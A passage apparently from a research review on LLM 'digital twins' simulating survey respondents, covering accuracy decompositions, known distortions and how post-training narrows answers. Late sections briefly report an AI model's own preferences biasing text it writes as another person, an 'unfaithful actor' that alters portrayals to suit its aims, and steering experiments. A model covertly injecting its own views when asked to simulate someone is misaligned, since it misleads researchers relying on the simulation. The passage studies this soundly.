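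A model could do almost as well along the rows without knowing anything about Ben, Carla or Dev. If it answered 8, 5 and 2 for all three, its correlation across questions would be at least 0.96 for each person. It would get no credit down the columns, because its answers would not vary from person to person. The next section separates these two kinds of success more formally by splitting each answer into the item mean and the person's departure from it.

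Park and colleagues' supplement reports some correlations both within each person and across people. For interview simulations, the correlation on personality traits is 0.83 across each person's traits and 0.56 across people. On the economic games, it is 0.48 across each person's choices but only 0.11 across people within a game. People are also less consistent by the second measure, with participants' own retest correlation on the games falling from 0.90 to 0.44.

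The method of calculation explains much of the difference between the two papers, but not all of it, since a correlation of 0.56 across people is still much higher than 0.197. The most likely reason for the rest is that Park and colleagues' questions were closer to the information their simulations had about each person. Someone who describes two years of anxiety to an interviewer has already given much of the information needed to answer a questionnaire about neuroticism, whereas a personality test gives only weak evidence about whether someone would share a particular news article. The simulations also used different models, so we can't tell from the two papers how much each difference contributed. But on the games, where the interviews contained almost nothing relevant, Park and colleagues' simulations did no better across people than the twins did on average in the 19 studies.

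### Five distortions, and which of them richer records reduce

Peng and colleagues describe five systematic distortions in their twins. Park and colleagues then looked for the same five in their own simulations. Comparing the results shows which distortions a better record and a newer model can reduce.

The twins' answers didn't differ enough from the model's default answers, a problem Peng and colleagues call insufficient individuation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of twins with full records differed on average by 0.175 from the empty persona's and by 0.252 from those of the people they represented. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues interpret this as too much shrinkage towards the prior, in the Bayesian terms of the previous section.

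The distances alone don't prove that, however. In the earlier example of Ana's far question, where the right weight for the record was only 0.2, the best possible estimates would lie about 3.6 points from the prior mean on average and about 7.1 points from people's true answers. Even an ideal predictor would therefore fail this test whenever records contained little about the question. A fairer comparison is with Park and colleagues' statistical model, which had learned the right amount of shrinkage from real answers. Its answers had 85% of the spread of people's answers, compared with 87% for the combined simulations and 70% for the demographic ones. With a rich record, then, the simulations' answers varied about as much as a good predictor's should.

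Park and colleagues' simulations also reversed the main result. On the survey, demographic simulations matched the empty persona's answer 75% of the time and the person's answer 61%. The combined simulations matched the empty persona's answer 64% of the time and the person's 73%. When their answer differed from the empty persona's, it matched the person's about two times in three.

The same test shows how narrow a simulator prior can be. Park and colleagues ran the empty persona 200 times, and on 83% of the questions it gave the same answer every time. Two hundred real people would never agree that much, so on most questions the prior this model expresses is close to a single opinion.

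The second distortion was stereotyping. A twin might answer as an average woman would, although its record describes a particular woman in detail. Peng and colleagues found that twins with full records were closer to twins built from demographics (0.132 apart) than to the empty persona or to the people themselves. Park and colleagues' simulations stereotyped heavily when built from short self-descriptions, agreeing with the demographic prediction 75% of the time and with the person 60% of the time. Those built from an interview or a survey alone still agreed slightly more often with the demographic prediction. Only those built from both agreed more often with the person (73%) than with the demographic prediction (69%). This is mildly encouraging for Ana, whose record has both an interview and survey answers, though the margin is small and the questions were ordinary ones.

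Representation bias means that twins are more accurate for some groups than for others. In the 19 studies, they did better for people with more education and higher incomes. Park and colleagues' demographic simulations had a gap of 6.9 percentage points between the best- and worst-predicted education groups, and the combined record narrowed it to 2.7. It also narrowed the gaps by income and political ideology, but widened the one by religious attendance from 2.7 to 3.9 points. Some of this unevenness comes from the people themselves, since those without a high school degree, who were the hardest to predict, also changed more of their own answers between the two surveys. Results differ for political moderates, whom Peng and colleagues' twins matched relatively well and Park and colleagues' interview-based simulations matched worst.

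The fourth distortion is ideological. Peng and colleagues' twins were more likely than the people they represented to think that others are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes for better healthcare. They were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm and less bothered by targeted advertising. They gave lower creativity ratings to ideas attributed to humans. Peng and colleagues suggest that these leanings could come from the training text, from post-training or from the standing instructions that developers give a model. None looks extreme on its own, but a company that used twins to find out whether applicants would mind an algorithm reading their applications would underestimate how much they mind.

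In Park and colleagues' results, the combined record cut the average error in the mean answer to a question from 0.31 to 0.16 standard deviations and left almost no political lean. But the combined simulations' answers about other people were still somewhat more positive than the participants' own. Answers from simulations based on surveys alone were more positive still, while those based on interviews alone were slightly too negative. The closest topic to technology in this comparison was confidence in science, where no version's answers showed noticeably more trust than the participants' did. The survey had no questions about hiring algorithms or targeted advertising, so it can't show whether a better record would correct leanings on those topics.

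Peng and colleagues call the last distortion hyper-rationality. Their twins tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with right answers, and their choices reflected better quantitative intuition than those of their human counterparts. They also failed to reproduce the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse option makes a similar but better one more popular. People tend to stick with default options, and the twins did so strongly in a famous published experiment but not in a new one that the researchers designed, which suggests that the twins were partly repeating published results.

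Richer records did not reduce this distortion overall. Park and colleagues measured how much more the simulations' choices in the games favoured their own earnings than people's choices did. The excess was 0.042 with demographics and 0.043 with the full record. The full record did bring the simulations closer to people in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate. In that game, 98% of the demographic simulations cooperated, compared with 70% of the full-record simulations and 64% of people. In the game with the common pot, people contributed 74% of their money and both kinds of simulation contributed 56%.

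"Rational" may be the wrong word for some of this behavior. The empty persona contributed exactly half its money to the pot, and sent exactly half to its partner in a trust game, where sending everything would have earned the most. The simulations stayed close to half in both games, as if the model started from a default and the record did little to change it. The games also don't address Peng and colleagues' other complaint, that twins show knowledge their subjects lack, and Park and colleagues did not test whether an interview helps prevent this.

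Their supplement also covers distortions beyond these five, and two of them matter for predicting reflective views. Ideology and attitudes were more closely linked in the simulations than in real people, with an average correlation of 0.57 for demographic simulations, 0.38 for combined ones and 0.26 for the participants. The simulations also overreacted to what they read. In one experiment, participants read about a nursing-home employee who had switched patients' medications, either on purpose or by accident, and the researchers measured how the employee's intent affected participants' interest in assigning blame. Across the five experiments, the combined simulations exaggerated such effects by a median factor of 4.9, and the demographic ones by 8.2. If the same happened with a year of reading about insects, a simulated Ana would change her mind far more than the real one.

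People who use twins may find it hard to allow for all this. Peng and colleagues asked 68 experts, mostly academics and managers, to predict the results of five experiments for both humans and twins. The range of the experts' predictions included the actual effect on humans in all five experiments, but the effect on twins in only two.

Peng and colleagues suggest that twins might be more useful as well-informed advisers than as copies of people. Railton's idealised adviser sounds similar, but it also knows everything about the person it advises. A twin's extra information about insects would not reveal what Ana would think of them.

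## Separating information about the person from the average answer

Ben, Carla and Dev all preferred hospitals to statues, so a model could match each of them well without knowing anything about them. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) estimated how much of the success of published simulations comes from general knowledge of what people prefer and how much from information about the individual. They also estimated how much there is to know about the individual, given that people don't always repeat their own answers.

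### Splitting an answer into parts

Suppose the three of them rate their support for public spending on a finer scale, from 0 to 100, and answer the same questions again a month later. Each cell shows the first answer, then the second.

| | Hospitals | Space research | Statues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 94 / 86 | 48 / 52 | 23 / 27 |
| Carla | 54 / 66 | 74 / 66 | 22 / 18 |
| Dev | 62 / 58 | 28 / 32 | 45 / 45 |
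| **Item mean** | 70 | 50 | 30 |

The item mean is the average human answer to one question, and a person's deviation is their answer minus that mean. In this invented example, Ben's deviation on hospitals is +24 the first time he answers and +16 the second. The part that repeats, about +20, is stable signal, and the 4 points by which each answer misses +20 are noise. Averaging the two answers cancels the noise exactly. Noise in real answers doesn't cancel so neatly, so researchers estimate its typical size across many people and questions instead of removing it from any single answer.

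The next table shows the stable deviations, each written as the sum of two parts.

| | Hospitals | Space research | Statues | Person signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | +20 = 5 + 15 | 0 = 5 − 5 | −5 = 5 − 10 | +5 |
| Carla | −10 = 0 − 10 | +20 = 0 + 20 | −10 = 0 − 10 | 0 |
| Dev | −10 = −5 − 5 | −20 = −5 − 15 | +15 = −5 + 20 | −5 |

Ben's stable deviations average +5, so he rates things slightly higher than other people do. This average is his person signal. What remains on each question (+15, −5 and −10) is his person-by-item signal. His first answer about hospitals is therefore 70 + 5 + 15 + 4 = 94. In symbols, the answer of person $p$ to item $i$ on occasion $t$ is

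$$z_{pit} = \mu_i + \theta_p + \gamma_{pi} + \varepsilon_{pit}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the item mean, $\theta_p$ the person signal, $\gamma_{pi}$ the person-by-item signal and $\varepsilon_{pit}$ the noise. (The full model also allows for small shifts in average answers between the two occasions.) A simulation that had learned only Ben's person signal would predict 75, 55 and 35. It would be 15 points too low on hospitals and 10 points too high on statues.

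The person-by-item signal includes orderly patterns such as political ideology, as well as quirks like Ahn and colleagues' example of someone who likes jazz but dislikes cilantro. A committed conservative answers above average on some policies and below average on others, and these deviations largely cancel in the person's average. Most of that person's ideology therefore counts as person-by-item signal, even though a good predictor could infer it from a few of their other answers.

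### What asking twice reveals

If noise on the two occasions is unrelated, only the stable signal makes people's first and second deviations resemble each other. The correlation between them then equals the stable share of the variance:

$$r = \frac{\text{stable variance}}{\text{stable variance} + \text{noise variance}}$$

The Twin-2K-500 participants answered 49 suitable questions twice, typically about four weeks apart, and the correlation was 0.612. So 61.2% of the variance in deviations was stable and 38.8% was noise. The person-by-item signal accounted for 54.8% of the variance and the person signal for only 6.4%. On the 0–100 scale, the standard deviation was about 19 points for the person-by-item signal, 7 for the person signal and 16 for the noise.

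The 61.2% is the retest ceiling for these questions, since no predictor can anticipate noise. This ceiling assumes that any change between a person's two answers is noise and any consistency is stable signal. But some people may have really changed their minds during the month, and others may have repeated an earlier answer because they remembered it.

### How much of a deviation the models predict

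Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average human answer to each item from both the answers and the predictions, then squared the correlation between the two sets of differences. A model that predicts the average answer for everyone gets no credit on this measure. They applied it to predictions for four datasets: 18 of the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, the repeated Twin-2K-500 questions, a 2016 American election survey (ANES), and SocSci210, a collection of social science experiments. The middle columns show ordinary accuracy out of 100.

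| Dataset and model | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the item mean | Deviations explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' studies, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.44% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.28% |
| ANES, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% |
| SocSci210, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.83% |

In all four datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than the simulation. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the average was calculated from other participants' answers to the same question, which the models didn't have. But it shows that predictions can reach an accuracy in the seventies without any information about the individual. On Twin-2K-500, the model reached 89.0% of people's own retest accuracy, and the average answer reached 92.6%.

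Researchers have seldom made this comparison. Ahn and colleagues found 52 empirical papers that apply simulated answers and present them favourably. Only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions, and none reported an item-mean baseline. One of the six was the 2024 version of Park and colleagues' interview study. The revised version does compare the simulations with the most common answer.

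The ANES figure is the highest mainly because of the questions on party identification and ideology. GPT-3 explained about 19% of the variance in the first and 21% in the second, but only 0.05% in patriotism.

To test whether the explained share of 4.44% could be an accident, Ahn and colleagues paired each participant in Peng and colleagues' studies with the predictions made for someone else in the same study. They repeated this 10,000 times, and the explained share never exceeded 0.036%. The small signal is therefore real and depends on matching the right record to the right person. However, the test doesn't show that the signal is very personal, because swapping people also scrambles their ages, sexes and incomes.

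*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found even less individual signal in a different set of Twin-2K-500 tasks. The researchers reconstructed 12 experiments on judgement and subtracted the average for each experimental condition from both people's and twins' answers. The median correlation between the remaining differences was 0.028. In the framing experiment, the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well (0.94 standard deviations, against 0.76 for people), but the correlation was 0.003, so they did not indicate which people would answer higher or lower than others in their condition. Because these tasks have little obvious connection to the records, the researchers added a study of how Democrats and Republicans see each other, in which a person's party clearly matters. The individual signal was somewhat stronger there, and newer models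 improved on it only unevenly.

The repeated answers in Twin-2K-500 also allow a comparison between the model and the person's own earlier answer, which the model never received. Ahn and colleagues measured how much of each signal a predictor recovers. For the person-by-item signal this is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{Cov}(\gamma,\hat\gamma)^2}{\text{Var}(\gamma)\,\text{Var}(\hat\gamma)}$$

where $\hat\gamma$ is the corresponding part of the predictions.

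| Predictor | Person signal recovered | Person-by-item signal recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The person's earlier answer | 88% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the record | 32% | 10% |

The earlier answer falls short of 100% because it is itself noisy. Given the variances Ahn and colleagues estimated, a single earlier answer should recover about 59% of the person-by-item signal, which is very close to what they found. The model did three times better at judging whether someone generally answers high or low than at judging where they depart from that pattern.

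Peng and colleagues asked each question only once, so nobody can calculate the same fractions directly for those studies. If the stable share is again 61.2%, GPT-4.1 recovered 9.0% of the person-by-item signal. If the stable share were only 30%, which would mean very unreliable answers, GPT-4.1 would have recovered about 26%.

### Richer records, other models and fine-tuning

Adding information to the record helped GPT-4.1 a little in Peng and colleagues' studies. The last two columns are in percentage points of the variance in deviations. They come from separate calculations and don't add up to the first.

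| Record | Deviations explained | Person signal | Person-by-item signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty persona | 0.10% | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Demographics | 2.19% | 0.00 | 3.11 |
| Summary of psychological traits | 2.50% | 0.83 | 2.46 |
| Full record | 4.44% | 1.55 | 4.31 |

Demographics alone recovered 3.11 of the 4.31 points of person-by-item signal that the full record recovered. This fits the suspicion of Peng and colleagues that twins depend mostly on group tendencies. It also fits the point about ideology, since age, sex and party do little to predict whether someone gives high answers in general but do help predict which questions they answer high on.

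Changing the model made little difference. With full records, GPT-5 explained 2.19% of the deviations, Gemini 3 Pro 2.81% and DeepSeek 3.44%. GPT-4.1 explained 4.44% with the randomness in its answers set to zero and 3.05% at its default setting, so differences in settings may matter as much as differences between models. On Twin-2K-500, results ranged from 3.87% to 6.21% across different models, prompts and output formats.

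Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested several newer open models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, on Twin-2K-500. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, but most correlations across people on a single question were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers would produce. In a separate test on personality questions, giving the model only the parts of the record most relevant to the trait worked nearly as well as giving it the whole record. A longer record seems to help mainly because it is more likely to contain something relevant.

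Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reproduce participants' answers to the older Twin-2K-500 questions, then tested it on their new studies. Fine-tuning raised the spread of its predictions on a typical question from 63% to 93% of the spread of people's answers, which made them look much more human. But the person-by-item signal it recovered fell from 4.31 points to 1.71.

The fine-tuned model's answers varied more, but a rough calculation suggests that most of the added variation did not match differences between the people. Raising the spread from 63% to 93% slightly more than doubles the variance of the predictions. If the extra variation had nothing to do with the individuals, that alone would cut the recovered signal to about 2.0 points. The model's average answers also got worse, missing the human item means by 20.3 points instead of 8.6. According to Peng and colleagues, the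 fine-tuned model followed instructions less well, which may be part of the explanation.

A lightly fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini did worse still on Twin-2K-500, falling from 5.67 points to 0.52. Its spread rose only from 58% to 72% of the human spread, which is too little to explain the fall. The model must also have lost some of the signal the original had. Zhang and Ma saw a related effect without training. When they adjusted models' personality answers to match the human distribution, correlations with individual people fell.

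Fine-tuning can work when the training data includes the questions being predicted. In SocSci210, a model fine-tuned directly on people's answers explained 7.57% of deviations in the 170 studies used for training, but 0.73% in 40 new studies. GPT-4o-mini, without this training, explained 1.77% in the new studies. In Park and colleagues' study, training on the target questions also raised the open model's accuracy by about six points.

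### Missing information or misused information

A language model that recovers a tenth of the signal may be working from a record that lacks the rest or using a good record poorly. To see how much the records contain, Ahn and colleagues trained a ridge regression, a linear formula that keeps its weights small to avoid fitting chance patterns. For each question, the formula learned from four fifths of the participants how answers were related to details in the records, then predicted everyone else's answers. It explained 9.00% of deviations in Peng and colleagues' studies and 15.35% in Twin-2K-500, compared with 4.44% and 5.28% for the language models.

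The records therefore contained at least two or three times as much usable information as the models extracted. But the regression had an advantage because it was fitted to many other people's answers to the target question. It could therefore pick up, for example, that people who score high on thrift dislike a certain advertisement. A language model has to guess such a connection from general knowledge, and it can guess wrong even if it reads the record correctly. Including those other people's answers in the model's prompt would make the comparison fairer.

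The regression also can't show that the records lack the rest of the signal. In Twin-2K-500, it left about 46 of the 61.2 stable points unexplained. Some of these may depend on combinations of traits that a linear formula misses, and some may depend on things nobody asked the participants about. The models recovered far more on questions about people's own policy preferences than on most others, possibly because the records covered politics better or because the models used political information better.

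Models can rely heavily on a person's record and still use it badly. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini short records of 14,000 real people from 28 European countries. Each record listed the person's country, nine facts about their circumstances and their ratings of 21 values, such as following traditions or caring for nature. The models then answered 15 attitude questions as that person. Their answers had correlations of 0.28 and 0.26 with individuals' real answers, compared with 0.44 for a regression trained on people's real answers.

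The models were responding to the records, which explained about 70% of the variance in their answers but only 19% of the variance in people's. Good predictions from such records should have about 19% of the variance of real answers. Gemini's answers had 87% of the human variance and GPT-5-mini's had 62%, so both varied less than people's answers but several times more than good predictions would. This complicates the idea that twins simply stay too close to the prior.

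Suchecki and Florès also found that the models relied on different parts of the record than they should have. Values accounted for about a third of what the records could predict in people's answers, but more than half in Gemini's answers and about seven tenths in GPT-5-mini's. The detail closest in meaning to the question tended to dominate the models' predictions. If Ana had mentioned in her interview that she loves animals, a model might predict her view on insects from that remark alone, although it may matter much less to her than what she said about triage.

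### Why one study found much more

Park and colleagues' simulations look far better on a similar measure. For each question in the General Social Survey, they correlated simulated and real answers across people, which removes the question's average answer. With interviews and survey answers combined, the correlation was 0.64 on questions with ordered answers and 0.76 on yes-or-no questions. People's retest correlations were 0.76 and 0.88. Squaring the simulations' correlations and dividing by the retest correlations suggests that the simulations captured roughly 54% and 66% of the stable signal, compared with about 9% in Twin-2K-500. Park and colleagues' correlations are estimates for the opinions underlying people's answers, which usually come out higher than correlations between the answers themselves, but that can't account for such a large difference.

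Park and colleagues also asked the model how likely each of 200 participants was to give each possible answer. They scored these forecasts on a scale where 0 means no better than always giving the sample's own distribution of answers and 1 means perfect. The simulations scored 0.03 with demographics, 0.21 with interviews and 0.28 with the combined record. So a language model can beat the average answer when it has a good enough record of the person.

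The newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, probably explains part of the better result. But how closely the records relate to the questions seems to matter more, because conventional statistical models show the same contrast. One matched the combined simulations on the General Social Survey, whereas the ridge regression explained only 15% of deviations in Twin-2K-500. The calculation that gave 54% and 66% gives about 3% for interview-based simulations on the economic games, which had little to do with the interviews.

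Several features of the study limit how far the one-tenth figure generalises. Ahn and colleagues analysed survey questions with ordered answer scales, using models and predictions that other researchers had released. None of the records included a long interview, the newest models were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the recovery fractions depend on a single set of repeated questions. A stronger model with Park and colleagues' records would do better on ordinary opinions. The figure seems a better guide to questions barely related to anything in the record.

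### Ana's departure from the average

Ana's answer after a year of reading about insect minds would have the same parts as Ben's answer about hospitals. The item mean would be the average answer of people who had spent a year this way. Nobody has had a group of people do this, so the model also has to estimate that average, and its best guess is its simulator prior. Ana's person signal would be her general tendency to give high or low ratings. When she reads about insects, she might think more about her stroke patients or more about triage. That difference would affect her answer to this question and few others, so it belongs almost entirely to her person-by-item signal.

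Suppose the model predicted the average exactly and also knew Ana's person signal. Her stable view would still typically be about 19 points from the prediction if people's views after the year differed as much as opinions do in Twin-2K-500, though the reading could also bring their views closer together or push them further apart. Recovering a tenth of the person-by-item signal would reduce the error to about 18 points. An earlier answer to the same question recovers 58% of that signal, which would reduce the error to between 12 and 13 points, but Ana can't have given one because she hasn't lived through the year. The nearest substitute would be her present opinion of insect welfare, which a researcher could ask her for. How much it would help depends on how far the reading changed her mind, and in which direction.

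## How training a model to be an assistant changes the people it simulates

Almost all the digital twins described so far ran on post-trained models, so some of their errors may come from post-training rather than from gaps in the record. Peng and colleagues, for example, suggested post-training as one possible source of their twins' ideological leanings. The most direct check is to compare a post-trained model with its base model.

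### How post-training narrows a model's answers

Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning. Developers fine-tune the base model on requests paired with good replies, written by people or other models, to make those replies more probable. Preference training comes next. A person or another model picks the better of two replies to the same request, and training makes replies like it more probable. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

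Preference training can turn a slight preference into near-unanimity. Suppose a base model answers the insect question as various retired nurses. Half of its replies dismiss the subject in a sentence and half weigh it up. Graders asked which reply is better choose the second kind 60% of the time. In the standard theory, the model that preference training aims for gives each reply $y$ the probability

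$$q(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $p(y)$ is the reply's probability before training, $R(y)$ is a reward inferred from the graders' choices, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. A 60–40 preference corresponds to a difference in reward of $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of a thoughtful reply rise by a factor of $1.5^{10}$, which is about 58, and 98% of the simulated nurses now weigh the subject up. The graders never said that nurses talk this way. They only said which reply they liked better.

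Real training may fall well short of this target, and it mostly uses an assistant's replies rather than nurses'. But the example shows why a model can lose answers that many people would give. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the same contrast in general terms. Pre-training penalises a model for leaving out anything that people often write, whereas preference training lets it produce only one kind of high-scoring answer.

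Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026) measured the loss of variety at each stage of post-training in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish a version from each stage. They drew 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the changes as percentages of the base model's variety.

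| Version | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | – | 93% |

The Think version's example replies came from only two other models, which probably explains its large early loss of variety. The Instruct version started from the instruction-tuned Think model. Further training on replies from more sources restored some variety, then preference training reduced it again. So the theory of rewards explains only part of the narrowing, and the choice of examples matters at least as much. In an older model, OLMo-2-7B, *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found a drop in variety at every stage.

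Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers to math and coding problems, which matters less than losing variety in opinions. On a set of prompts about contested topics, the Think version lost 78% of the base model's variety. Its answers still contradicted each other, but Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected different viewpoints or just incoherence. Vocabulary stayed varied or became more varied, so ten answers from a simulated Ana could be ten differently worded versions of one opinion.

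Turning off the Think version's written reasoning did not restore the variety, which suggests the narrowing is in the model itself, not in the reasoning it writes before answering.

### Answering as people and estimating their answers

Grief-Albert and colleagues distinguish two ways of getting a group's opinions from a model. In emulation, the model answers as one participant at a time, and the researcher counts the answers. In estimation, the model estimates what percentage of the group would choose each option.

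The researchers compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 questions about economic life from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey. For emulation, each model gave 100 free-text answers to each question, and another model matched these to the survey's four options. They did this for Americans in general and for six groups, such as Democrats, Protestants and people with high incomes. The table shows the average percentage of answers that would have to move to a different option to match the real results.

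| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 26.3 | 45.8 | 23.6 | 21.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.8 | 37.2 | 27.8 | 28.5 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 27.4 | 42.7 | 22.3 | 18.5 |

The base models were better at emulation for every group. Post-trained models were better at estimation in the two larger pairs and about equal to the base model in the smallest. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on estimation, had the lowest error of all, at 14.2.

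The base models' win at emulation is less impressive than it looks, because giving every option an equal share has an error of 27.1. They clearly beat equal shares on a second measure, which penalises near misses less, but 13% to 21% of their answers were too garbled to match to any option. With the larger models, a researcher who only wants a group's percentages would do better to ask the post-trained version for an estimate than to count a base model's answers.

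Emulation by base models also shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while emulation by post-trained models roughly doubled them. If 20% of Democrats' answers would have to change to match Republicans', the figure would be about 14% in the base models' emulations and about 40% in the post-trained models'. The base models were better at showing which groups differ most from each other.

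Within a group, by contrast, the post-trained models' answers were too similar. Judging by shared word pairs, they were 8 to 14 times as similar to each other as the base models' answers, even though the researchers had increased the randomness. A post-trained model might therefore portray retired nurses as too different from everyone else and too similar to each other, and both errors would give Ana's occupation too much weight.

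### Questions that people dispute

Hu and colleagues tested 45 models on 20 datasets that range from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas and economic choices. They scored a model 0 if it gave every option an equal share and 100 if it matched the human answers exactly. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

They also compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, disappeared at the equivalent of a 76–24 split on a yes-or-no question, and became a loss on the most disputed questions. A statistical analysis divided the overall effect into a gain of 6.46 points, probably from following instructions better, and a loss of 1.74 points from less varied answers.

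The models in this comparison differed both in post-training and in how they were questioned. Hu and colleagues read the base models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters. They asked the post-trained models to state percentages, which is estimation, because this was much more accurate for those models. If that was the best way to question them, switching from emulation to estimation doesn't remove all the damage on disputed questions, which could easily include public spending on insect welfare.

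Even the best models were often worse at predicting people's answers about manipulating others or believing in conspiracies than a guess that gave every possible answer an equal share. Hu and colleagues suggest that training a model to avoid such attitudes may make it worse at simulating people who hold them.

These results all concern groups, but Ana is one person with a record. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is closer to her case, because in many of its tasks a model sees several of one person's earlier answers and must predict the next. Across all the tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of ability, examples in the prompt helped models about as much after post-training as before, so the models hadn't simply become worse at using a prompt.

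One task was to predict the answers of individuals in the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. The base version of Gemma 3 12B predicted 42.1% of the answers correctly, and the post-trained version 40.4%. But the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to a person's real answer fell from about 22% to under 2% after post-training, because the post-trained version was far too confident when it was wrong.

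Sorensen and colleagues suspect that post-training makes the simulator prior so strong and narrow that examples in a prompt can't easily override it. As a remedy, they trained the base model on many sequences of answers, each from a single person or other source, so it had to use the early answers to predict the later ones. On the World Values Survey task, the resulting model's typical probability for the real answer was about 26%, slightly higher than the base model's.

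### An assistant playing Ana

Marks and colleagues' account of the Assistant may explain these results. If a post-trained model produces the Assistant's version of Ana, it is like an author writing about an actor playing her. Grief-Albert and colleagues call this second-order simulation.

Marks and colleagues distinguish a faithful actor, which portrays a character as realistically as possible, from an unfaithful one, which changes the portrayal to suit its own aims. Either could portray Ana inaccurately, since even a faithful actor may have a limited range.

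Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied how three open models represent the Assistant. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and had it answer the same 240 questions in every role. They averaged the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, for each role and then looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters at one end to roles such as reviewer and consultant at the other. When the model answered as itself, its activity lay almost at the consultant end.

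A very similar direction exists in the base version of one of these models, so post-training does not seem to create it. When the researchers pushed two base models towards the Assistant end, the models more often continued "My job is to" as a therapist or consultant would, and less often mentioned a religious purpose. This is a reason for some caution about Ana. As a retired nurse, she is already close to the kind of helpful professional the Assistant seems to develop from, so a simulation of her could sound convincing while mostly expressing the Assistant's outlook.

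Lu and colleagues also tested how fully a post-trained model takes on a role. They chose 50 roles near the Assistant end, because models tended to adopt these while still describing themselves as AI. When the researchers told Qwen 3 32B it was an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. After they pushed its activity away from the Assistant end, it said it had been born in São Paulo. When pushed further, some models wrote mystical, theatrical prose.

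The experiment shows that a model can keep its identity as an assistant while playing an assigned role, and that changing its internal activity can weaken that identity. However, the researchers asked the models about their identity, not their opinions on topics such as public spending. A model that invents a birthplace in São Paulo isn't necessarily better at predicting a real economist's opinions.

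### Or simply less variety

Grief-Albert and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation: post-training only makes a model's answers less varied, and the model simulates Ana directly rather than through an Assistant. Less varied answers can still widen the gap between groups. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans favour some policy. Squaring the probability of each answer and rescaling, which mildly favours the most common answer, gives about 60% and 40%. The gap between the parties doubles from 10 to 20 points, much as it did in the post-trained models, without any stereotype or Assistant. Where two groups share the same majority opinion, the same operation can shrink the difference between them.

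The doubled differences are also evidence against a crude version of the Assistant account, in which every character's opinion is an average of the person's and the Assistant's. Averaging would make groups more alike. In a more careful version, the Assistant exaggerates when it plays people unlike itself. This fits the results but would be harder to prove wrong.

Better evidence that an Assistant is playing the simulated person would be answers that shift toward the Assistant's own views. Suppose a base model predicts that most people like Ana would oppose spending on insects, while the post-trained model favors it in answers about its own view. If training only makes answers less varied, the post-trained model's simulated Anas should oppose the spending even more uniformly than the base model's. If an Assistant is playing Ana, more of them should support it than in the base model. Researchers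 could run this test now with any openly available base model and its post-trained version, using a group whose real opinions they know.

One result in Marks and colleagues suggests that the training does more than reduce variety. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue, rather than reply to, an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between a harmless probability puzzle and a plan to poison a city's water. It continued with the result that selected the puzzle 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. When the researchers varied the tasks and swapped which side of the coin went with which, the model still tended to favour the outcome that matched Claude's preferences. The base version gave each side about 50%. A loss of variety could make a model favour heads, but it wouldn't make the favoured side change to match the Assistant's preferences. So at least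 in this model, those preferences affect text it writes as someone else. The model had no record from which to predict the coin flip, though, and two hours of Ana's own words might leave less room for the effect.

Another test, combining the two lines of work, would push a post-trained model away from the Assistant end while it answers as real people whose answers researchers already have, then compare the result with the effect of adding randomness. If the push made its predictions of individuals more accurate and the added randomness did not, that would be strong evidence that an Assistant stands between the model and the person it simulates.

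### The model's opinions in characters and estimates

The same difficulty affects attempts to measure a model's own values while it plays a character. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scores the political values that models express during long role-plays, but acknowledges that it can't fully separate the model's values from the character's. Separating them requires a baseline, such as a real person's answers or those of a base model playing the same part.

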